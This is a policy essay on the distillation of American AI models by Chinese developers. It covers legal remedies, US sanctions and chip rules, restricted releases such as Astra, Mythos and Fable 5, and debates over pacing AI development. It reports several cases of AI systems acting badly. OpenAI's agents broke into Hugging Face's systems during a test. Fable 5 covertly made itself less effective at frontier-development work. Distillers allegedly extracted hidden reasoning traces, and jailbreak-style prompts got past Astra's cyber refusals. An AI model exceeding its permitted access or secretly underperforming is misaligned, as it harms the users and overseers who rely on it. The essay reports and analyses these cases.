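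In practice, teacher models are not fully interchangeable. Claude seems to have been unusually good for agentic tasks, so losing access to it might hurt a distiller even with Astra available. Everyone's protection therefore depends on the least protected provider whose model is good enough for the distiller's purpose. The same applies to the routes to a single model. Anthropic's new rules for reasoning also cover customers who reach Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since distillers could otherwise use those routes.

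Each provider therefore has little reason to act alone. A provider that does so loses revenue from the customers it turns away, some of whom switch to a competitor, and the lead it was trying to protect shrinks anyway. Anthropic has called on all model developers and cloud companies to take part, which would also keep it from being the only one to lose revenue.

### Sources that stay open

In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) says that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that conversations bought from third parties are much harder to deal with. For example, a programmer may use Claude through a reseller that copies every conversation and sells the copies. Anthropic then sees requests from a real person with a real problem, and nothing in them shows where the answers will end up. The buyer, however, can't choose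 the questions and gets only the visible output. Anthropic can close the reseller's accounts if it finds them, but it can't retrieve the conversations already sold.

Text on the open web is even harder to control. DeepSeek says the web pages it used to pre-train V3 contained answers from OpenAI's models. To keep its models' answers off such pages, a provider would have to forbid customers to publish what they had paid for.

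American companies also publish the parameters of some models. OpenAI did so with GPT-oss-20b, which the NSA, CISA and FBI list among the models that Moonshot distilled. Anyone who runs this model on their own machines can read its complete reasoning and the probability of every token, much as Hinton and colleagues could with their teacher model in 2015. OpenAI can't stop them by banning accounts or withdrawing the model. However, GPT-oss-20b is far weaker than Astra or Claude Opus and can't replace them on the hardest tasks.

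## What can governments and courts do about it?

A provider that can't keep copiers out can still sue them or ask its government to punish them. American developers have mostly turned to the government. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global in September 2026 that the developers preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, it announced no lawsuit, as Lichtenberg noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026).

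### Four grounds for a lawsuit

Distillation itself is legal in the United States, so a provider would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. The most obvious claim is breach of contract. The provider must prove that the defendant accepted its terms, broke them and caused a loss. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, so the breach may be fairly easy to show. It is harder to prove that the developer accepted the terms. If a reseller opened the account under an invented name, the developer can say that it never agreed to them. The loss is also hard to prove, because it depends on how much the answers improved the rival model, which nobody has measured.

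Copyright is probably the weakest claim. The provider would have to own a copyright in the answers, but American law protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture made by a computer program. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give the customer any rights the company has in an answer.

To win a trade secret claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a provider must show that the information is valuable because it is secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant got it by improper means, such as deception. An answer that anyone can buy is hard to call a secret, and the act allows reverse engineering. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate, because providers encrypt them and distillers allegedly used tricks to extract them. The scale of the collection may also help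 the provider's case. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, a private plaintiff generally has to show that someone deliberately used a computer without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to see information don't break this law by using that information for a forbidden purpose. The ruling probably protects a paying customer who trains a model on another model's answers. The claim is stronger against someone who returns under a false name after a ban. In 2016, Facebook won a case against a company that kept using its site after Facebook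 had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) writes that trade secret and computer fraud laws are unlikely to be enough against coordinated extraction on an industrial scale.

Even with a strong case, an American AI provider would find it hard to enforce a judgment against a company in China. The two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments, and DeepSeek and Moonshot probably own little in the United States that a court could seize. Evidence is an even bigger problem. The provider would need to see the training data, but China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give a foreign court data stored in China without official approval. The provider would also have to open its own records to the defendant's lawyers.

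Such cases can succeed. Motorola won a judgment of more than $400 million against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, for stealing trade secrets. But Hytera sold radios in the United States, and Motorola could show that engineers who left for Hytera had taken thousands of its documents. A company with a large international business, such as Alibaba, has more to lose from a lawsuit than DeepSeek does.

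### What Washington has done so far

The table lists the main American measures and their status in early December 2026. Only the chip rule imposes a legal restriction that directly affects Chinese developers, and it applies whether or not they distil.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Introduced 15 April | Bill, approved by one House committee |
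| White House memo on distillation | 23 April | Issued; guides federal agencies |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum | 5 June | Issued; instructs federal agencies |
| Sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation | July | Threat |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced 22 October | Bill in committee |
| Rule on computing power rented abroad | Announced 16 November | In force since 19 November |

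In the April memo he signed for the White House, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities based mainly in China of extracting capabilities from American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he promised that the government would warn companies about such attempts, help them coordinate and work with them on better defences. He promised only to explore options for punishment. Defense One (2026) notes that the memo names no company. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says that the day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

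Helping companies coordinate may require a change in the law, or at least official guidance. Competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, and the companies weren't sure how much they could share. Just Security argues that narrow exchanges about attackers would probably be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will limit them until the authorities confirm this. The antitrust authorities gave such an assurance for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress wrote it into law a year later. A bipartisan bill from Reps. Whitesides and Latta and Sens. Schiff and Banks would let AI developers share more information about threats, according to Whitesides' office.

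According to Caixin Global, the June memorandum required agencies to partner with companies to protect advanced AI from distillation. Like most of the April memo, it dealt with defence rather than punishment. That month Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Straits Times as *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026), that the administration was reluctant to punish anyone. In 2025 a committee of several agencies had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List, a blacklist of companies to which Americans may not export goods, software or technology without a licence. The Commerce Department had not added DeepSeek or more than 100 other approved companies, because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, which controls much of the world's supply of rare earth minerals. The department had added no one to the list since October 2025.

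### The bill against model extraction

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 unanimously on 22 April. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from closed American models, along with the resellers that supply them with accounts. The government would publish their names, and a committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could also block their property under a 1977 emergency powers law, which would stop Americans from doing business with them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million up to 2031.

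The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced and before the committee amended it, defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, by getting around access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the number and timing of requests, their focus on particular skills, and the use of coordinated accounts. Providers already have this kind of evidence, so the government could act without seeing a Chinese company's training data.

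Maldonado supports the bill but argues that breaching a provider's terms should not be enough to trigger federal sanctions, because those terms are private contracts that vary between providers and change often. A company could widen the law's reach by rewriting its own terms. She would require both account fraud and systematic extraction. The bill also defines potential attackers broadly, to include any foreign developer. A French start-up that trained on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms could therefore end up on the list, while an American start-up that did the same could not.

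The public list is also disputed. Maldonado expects it to rely on what AI companies report about their rivals, and wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name. Just Security welcomes the required assessments because they would examine how much each developer depends on distillation, which the public record doesn't show. The assessments would be useful if the agencies investigated for themselves. The agencies muddled the dates in their September advisory on DeepSeek, which is a reason to ask for the summaries Maldonado wants.

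H.R. 8283 was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it and the administration to put the accused developers on the Entity List. The bill's supporters could attach it to the annual defence bill, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate failed in July to open debate on its version of the defence bill.

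The AI Cyber Defense Act is milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Its Republican sponsor, Pat Harrigan, fears that China is deliberately staying 6 to 12 months behind at 5% to 10% of the cost, and will start spending heavily once American companies run out of money.

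### Chengdu, the threats and Beijing's reply

The Straits Times, citing anonymous sources, reports that US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. The US officials warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments. The description of the Chinese reply comes from the American side.

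The release of Kimi K3 that month made the dispute public. After Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. The same day, ministers from 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, issued a joint statement in Chengdu that backed open-source AI and called for respect for intellectual property, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

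China's commerce ministry responded the following Monday, accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism" and saying it would take "all necessary measures" if American action harmed Chinese interests, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. It did not specify the measures. The ministry also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* reports. That is plausible, but it isn't necessarily the same offence, because DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it.

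Chinese developers seem less sure than their government that they have done nothing wrong. One person told Reuters that they had asked China's industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data.

### The November chip rule and the summit

The rule of 16 November concerns the American chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies based in China access to computing power above a set limit. The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 H100 chips, on which V3's pre-training would have taken about five months instead of less than two. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to several countries that Washington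 sees as routes to China, including Malaysia and Thailand.

Some data centres were already renting out more than the limit. The Commerce Department said in guidance on 1 December that operators needing permission to continue must obtain it by 17 February 2027, and that it would decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule also repealed an export control on the parameters of advanced models, part of a Biden-era regulation that the administration had said it would not enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

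Presidents Trump and Xi met at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They spoke warmly of each other, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They had already extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, which gives both governments a reason to avoid new penalties before then.

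The rule may slow Chinese developers more than any measure aimed at distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an anonymous source who says that Moonshot expects at least 12 months between major releases, instead of six, if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation slow the smaller updates that depend on post-training, while a shortage of chips delays the big pre-training runs behind new flagship models. He also expects the shortage to push China towards its own chips and make its AI industry harder to cut off later.

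### Did American developers do the same?

The charge of hypocrisy against OpenAI, that it had trained on other people's work without permission, applies to Anthropic too. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book for roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by writers who said it had downloaded their work from pirate libraries. When Anthropic complained of copying five months later, Lichtenberg found little sympathy for it online. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

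The developers reply that training on published text is fair use, an exception in American copyright law for uses that create something new. In the authors' case, the judge partly agreed, ruling that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic also accepts that distillation can be legitimate. It objects to DeepSeek using fake accounts and breaking its terms of service, while most authors had no such contract with Anthropic to enforce.

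This reply works better for contract claims than for ownership claims. If a model may learn from a novel without the novelist's permission, it is hard to see why it may not learn from Claude's answers, which probably have no copyright. A court might still treat distillers more harshly, because fair use depends partly on whether the copy competes with the original, and Kimi clearly competes with Claude. But OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that American developers needed broad freedom to train on other people's work, so it can't easily ask for a general rule against learning without permission and would do better to argue narrowly against deception.

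Some American companies don't want a broad crackdown either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Chinese open models "excellent" and urged the government to let American companies use them, according to The Next Web. On 24 July he published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that called distillation an essential technique and asked policymakers to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures. Nvidia has an obvious interest, since companies need chips to run open models themselves. But the letter's distinction between a common technique and fraudulent access is close to Maldonado's.

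### Would sanctions stop the copying?

Just Security argues that only the government can make distillation unprofitable, because the harshest penalty a provider can impose on its own is closing accounts. It recommends that the administration start with the Entity List and keep full blocking sanctions in reserve. If the president can choose whether to impose those sanctions, Chinese developers have a reason to stop copying in return for leniency.

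The Commerce Department put SenseTime on the Entity List in 2019 and Z.ai in January 2025, and Anthropic accuses both of training on Claude's answers after they were listed. They were listed for other reasons, so giving up distillation would not have got them off the list. Still, being on the list didn't prevent the alleged copying, and the government can't threaten companies with a listing they already have.

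Threats don't seem to have worked on Moonshot either. One of the anonymous sources in The Business Times says that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use. If that is true, it kept distilling after Bessent's warning. It had some reason to doubt the warning, since DeepSeek had stayed off the Entity List for more than a year after its listing was approved. Threats may work better on companies with a large business abroad, such as ByteDance, which reportedly gave up distillation partly to avoid trouble with the White House.

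The chip rule can't deter distillation, because it applies to companies whether or not they copy. It may even make copying more attractive, since the rule makes computing power scarce and distillation requires less of it.

Some measures would affect American users more than others. An Entity List designation covers only exports, so it would mainly burden cloud providers and others that do business with the listed company. Blocking sanctions would go much further and bar Americans from paying Moonshot for access to Kimi, which costs a fraction of what American developers charge. Just Security warns that sanctions would also raise hard questions for American companies whose products are built on Chinese open-weight models. Many of these companies would have to switch to more expensive models, including some from the companies that made the accusations.

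Blocking sanctions on the developers would probably do more to deny Americans cheap models than to stop the copying. Chinese users would keep their access, and other Chinese developers could still learn from any open-weight model published by a sanctioned company. The technology editor quoted in Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* said, "You can't stop software at the border." Penalties for the resellers and account brokers look more promising, particularly for those outside China that need American banks and cloud services. These penalties would make each stolen answer more expensive but let American companies keep using the Chinese models they already have.

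## Is restricting access worth more than moving faster?

Sanctions seem unlikely to stop the copying, so the American lead depends mostly on what the companies do themselves. They can develop faster, release less of what they develop, or guard it better. Each of these takes staff, chips and money from the others, and distillation is only one way a company can lose its advantage.

### Answers, weights and ideas

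A follower can also steal a model's weights (its parameters) or learn the methods used to build it. Stolen weights are far more useful than a collection of answers, because the thief can run the model at once, read its hidden reasoning and the probability of every token, and train away its refusals. Leaked methods don't provide a model, but they spare the follower failed experiments. ChinaTalk lists spies, researchers' blog posts and house parties in San Francisco among the ways that ideas get out. Followers can also legally buy practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Leading developers pay a premium for the newest tasks, and the sellers often offer the same ones more widely and far more cheaply a few months later.

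| | Distillation | Theft of weights | Leaks of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop faster | Wider gap in points, but better teachers for the follower | Stolen models go out of date sooner | Leaked methods go out of date sooner |
| Release less | Fewer or older answers to copy | No protection | No protection |
| Guard better | Account checks, hidden reasoning, filters | Secure servers, limits on outgoing data, staff vetting | Secrecy among staff, less publishing |

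Limits on a model's outputs don't prevent theft of its weights or leaks of methods. A company that keeps a model off the market still stores the weights on a server, and a rival that can't buy access has more reason to steal them. Protecting the weights doesn't stop distillation either. CNAS (2026) points out that American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes against disloyal employees, and that distillation gets around these defences.

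No single defence protects a model's weights, its answers and the research behind it, partly because they involve such different amounts of data. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a secret model the size of V3 would take up 671 gigabytes. If its owner limited the data leaving its servers to one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost eight days to copy the model, and someone might notice. A company can't apply such a cap to the answers it sells. The 755 billion tokens that Alibaba may have collected from Claude would come to about 3 terabytes at four bytes each, more than four times the size of V3, and Anthropic's own systems would have delivered them. A research idea takes up almost no space, since one sentence is enough to explain that GRPO replaces a second network with a group average.

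### How much speed is protection worth?

The model of leader and follower gives a rough estimate of how much extra speed would match a given amount of protection. Suppose again that the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower gains 10 from its own research, and k = 1. Stopping half of the distillation, and so a quarter of the copying, increases the follower's lag from four months to a little over five. The leader could achieve the same lag by gaining 18 points a year, 20% more than before.

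Larger gains are much harder to get from speed. Halving all the copying would raise the lag to eight months. To match that through speed alone, the leader would need a pace g for which:

1 − 10/g = 8/12

This gives g = 30, twice the original pace. However fast the leader went, the lag would never reach 12 months.

Moving faster is also more dangerous than restricting access, even when both produce the same lag. Once the gap has settled, the follower improves as fast as the leader. If the leader moves faster, both countries improve by 30 points a year, compared with 15 if copying is halved instead, so both reach dangerous capabilities much sooner. Anyone who cares about safety as well as the lead should therefore prefer restricting access, as long as it works. That is uncertain. Anthropic's own figures show a large drop in harvested data, but distillers may have moved to OpenAI.

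Theft could undo much of this. If the follower stole the leader's newest model and could run and build on it, the gap would fall from 5 points to zero. A year later the gap would be back to only about 3 points, or about 6 if the leader had sped up to 20 points a year. A company that spends its whole security budget on watching customers therefore takes a large risk by leaving its servers unprotected.

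### Astra's missing exploits

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, said that GPT-6 Astra could find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety rules. OpenAI therefore gave the model's most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

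Everyone else gets a more limited version. It reviews code for security flaws and patches them, but will not write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw can be attacked (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

Refusing cyber requests is meant to prevent attacks, but it also makes it harder for distillers to collect exploits. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% still matters because an attacker may need only one working exploit, but a distiller needs thousands of examples. At those rates, 1,000 requests would yield at most 85 answers from Astra instead of 410 from Sol, and each request risks getting the account banned. A real distiller might, however, find better prompts than OpenAI's.

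This restriction protects only a narrow part of what Astra can do. Building exploits is, as ChinaTalk puts it, "just coding aimed at someone else's systems", and OpenAI sells Astra's ordinary coding skills to anyone who pays. A follower could use Astra's outputs to train a model to program, then have that model practise attacks through reinforcement learning, since a program can check whether an exploit works. The restriction may delay a copier in this field, but it doesn't stop anyone from distilling Astra's other skills, as DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly did within weeks.

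The restriction also affects honest customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. They may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitoring system pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action, but in the API the task stops.

### Mythos for fifty organisations

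Anthropic had gone further in April, announcing Claude Mythos Preview but not releasing it to the public. Dataconomy (2026) reports that around 50 organisations received access, and calls this approach more limited than OpenAI's programme for verified defenders. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could buy. It passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*. Like OpenAI later, Anthropic sold the general capability and held back the parts it considered most dangerous.

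The restriction on Mythos probably gave defenders about five months before Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to matching its hacking ability. Whether that was worth it depends on how many flaws the 50 organisations found and fixed in that time. After that, foreign banks and hospitals outside the programme could download from a Chinese developer roughly what Anthropic had declined to sell them, but criminals could download it too.

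The American government has also restricted access, and more bluntly. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. That includes citizens of allied countries and many engineers at American companies. Such an order gives foreign companies a good reason to build their products on models they can download and keep, and the best of those are mostly Chinese.

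### Fable 5 and the competition

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on its help with developing frontier language models, a restriction aimed directly at the race. The limits stayed hidden for only days. The system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's abilities and risks, mentioned work such as building pre-training pipelines, connecting chips for large training runs and designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the card as saying that Anthropic would make Claude less effective at this work by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations or lightly retraining it. Mint reports that Anthropic wanted to prevent foreign adversaries from getting ahead of the United States in chips and language models.

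There was a reasonable case for limiting such help. A developer can use Claude to build a better training system without training on any of its answers, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude for this kind of work. Filters designed to detect attempts to extract reasoning would miss such work.

The secrecy was much harder to defend. Ready (2026), who runs a small travel app and trains its ranking model himself, wrote in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that if Claude gave him bad advice, he couldn't tell whether it had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or a hidden rule had applied. Many ordinary software companies now train small models, so the line between their work and frontier development is unclear. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the covert approach "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

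Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would receive a reason for any refusal. The model's 319-page system card had disclosed the restriction, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the documentation had not. Users would still never have known when the restriction affected their own requests.

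But Anthropic kept the restriction itself, and some critics object to that too. Willison (2026) would prefer the company to drop this category of refusals. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse, in which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier development and everyone else would have access. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing. His rule would also erode the American lead, because it would help followers catch up. By contrast, Anthropic's measure hindered other developers but left Anthropic free to use Claude to build its successors, so such a measure can protect a lead but doesn't slow the frontier.

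### What restrictions cost

The most direct cost of restricting access is lost revenue. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Because revenue pays for chips, a company that turns away too many customers may also develop AI more slowly.

But not every restriction loses money. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new chief revenue officer treats sales of AI for cyber defence as a main priority. Defenders may pay well for features that attackers can't get. ChinaTalk expects that American companies would lose money if they delayed their releases, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese developers. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. That figure understates the competition,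 because most of the Chinese companies give away their best models. Anthropic loses revenue when a customer replaces Claude with a downloaded copy of Kimi, even if Moonshot earns nothing.

Safeguards can drive customers away too. To run its safety filters on Fable 5, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model for this reason, although the company used other Claude models under an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing.

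Restrictions also conflict with the aim of getting the rest of the world to use American AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told the leaders of Congress in May that the American lead would matter only if the country put AI to use, including by supporting allies (Lehane (2026)). Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 combines tighter chip controls and action against distillation with faster adoption of AI by democracies. The two companies can restrict access and promote adoption at the same time up to a point, but every identity check and blocked region slows adoption a little.

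A model that few people can use also gets less outside scrutiny. Ordinary users and independent researchers try things that a company's testers never thought of, and they publish what they find. Amodei wants to replace some of this scrutiny with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators, who could examine the training process, which customers never see. But a small team can't try as many things as millions of users.

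Restricted access also gives more power to those who have it. Kumari notes that Sam Altman named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two major risks of AI. A company that reserves its strongest model for itself and selected partners adds to that risk. CFR mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the NSA to help with offensive cyber operations. Such work may be justified, but few outsiders can judge whether it is.

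Copying also makes voluntary restrictions harder to maintain. Several AI companies decide whether to release a model by estimating its "marginal risk", the danger it would add to what is already available. Wildeford and Bearman warn that a less safe Chinese model raises the existing level of danger, which gives American companies an excuse to release riskier models. Once anyone can download GLM-5.3, for example, a company could argue that selling exploits of similar quality does little extra harm.

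### Does a short lead leave no time to spare?

Accelerationists, who want faster AI development, see easy copying as a reason to hurry. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Their strongest argument is that a lead of even a few months gives the United States time to prepare. If a rival can match every new American model within half a year, the United States has only that half-year to repair its software, prepare its defences and learn how the model behaves. Defenders had about that long with Mythos. A slower leader would have less time, and one that fell behind would have to defend itself against models it had never been able to study. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* adds that every month of lead matters for safety too, because two rivals in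 a very close race would feel forced to abandon caution.

The weak point in the argument for moving faster is the assumption that China would keep its pace if the United States slowed down. That would require much of China's progress to come from its own research and chips. Enough of it probably does to make a long American halt dangerous, but that doesn't make every delay dangerous. *The Free World Must Prevail* also argues for a lead, not simply for speed, and warns that China could become competitive unless American companies greatly improve their security.

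### Slower releases or slower development

Advocates of restraint draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argue that a follower that learns from American releases will slow down when those releases do. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American progress at all. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on automated research to shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it, while longer delays before release might even widen it.

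Most safety rules would delay the United States much less than a general slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would affect the race with China by perhaps 1% to 2%. If that is right, the United States could adopt them without losing much of its lead, even if China copied nothing.

But most of the good news about the lead comes from slower releases, not slower development. A company that holds back a finished model can keep building the next one. Holding a model back may be enough to protect against misuse by customers. It does little about the danger that a model acts on its own, which OpenAI treats as a separate problem because it can arise during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Limiting what customers could do would not have prevented this, since no customer took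 part.

To reduce that danger, a company has to slow the development itself. OpenAI did so after the break-in, when it paused some of its training for two weeks to improve its security and monitoring. It didn't restart its largest training run until 28 August. A leading company therefore gave up some of its lead for safety, but only a matter of weeks, and only after something had gone wrong.

### How much time would protection buy?

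A third group wants to protect American models so that developers can slow down without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study, but that researchers could use the time now because models do show it. Pacing, as he calls it, means giving companies long enough to make their models safe and outside evaluators long enough to confirm it. It doesn't mean stopping all training.

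Amodei calls for measures against distillation in the essay, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants stronger protection against model theft. He thinks distillation must be stopped before the democracies can safely take more time. Advocates of restraint see distillation as a reason China would slow down too.

The leader-follower model partly supports his approach. If the leader stopped, a follower with k = 1 whose own research added 10 points a year would pass it after about five months. With half the copying, that would take almost ten months, because the follower would start eight months behind instead of four. Protection therefore roughly doubles the time available, provided the follower doesn't make up for the loss by doing more research.

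Ten months is still less than the "extra year or two" Amodei wants. ChinaTalk estimates that even a complete end to copying would leave China only 13 to 14 months behind, and the United States would have to use nearly all of that lead to gain one year. Preventing copying can't provide the time Amodei wants unless the lead also grows for another reason, such as China losing access to American chips.

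An agreement with China, which could provide more time, is the third step of Amodei's plan, after embedded evaluators and coordination among democracies. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the US and Chinese governments use their talks on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance.

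In the November sequel, Amodei proposes a law setting speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human control. He still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. He also admits that a leading company "accelerates the field". Critics of the race make a similar point about copying.

More time helps only if developers use it for safety, and a protected lead is just as useful to a company that wants to race. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

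### Could a long lead be dangerous?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that if one country came close to controlling AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would sabotage the project through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the threat of such sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

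Distillation plays no real part in their argument, but it affects both halves. Terrorists don't need to steal an American model's weights if another developer distils its capabilities and publishes the resulting model, so protecting the weights is not enough. Distillation may also make sabotage less likely, because a rival that can keep up by copying has less reason to attack a data centre. If so, an American government that stopped all copying would have to consider how China might react. This worry is minor with a lead of eight months but more serious with the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.
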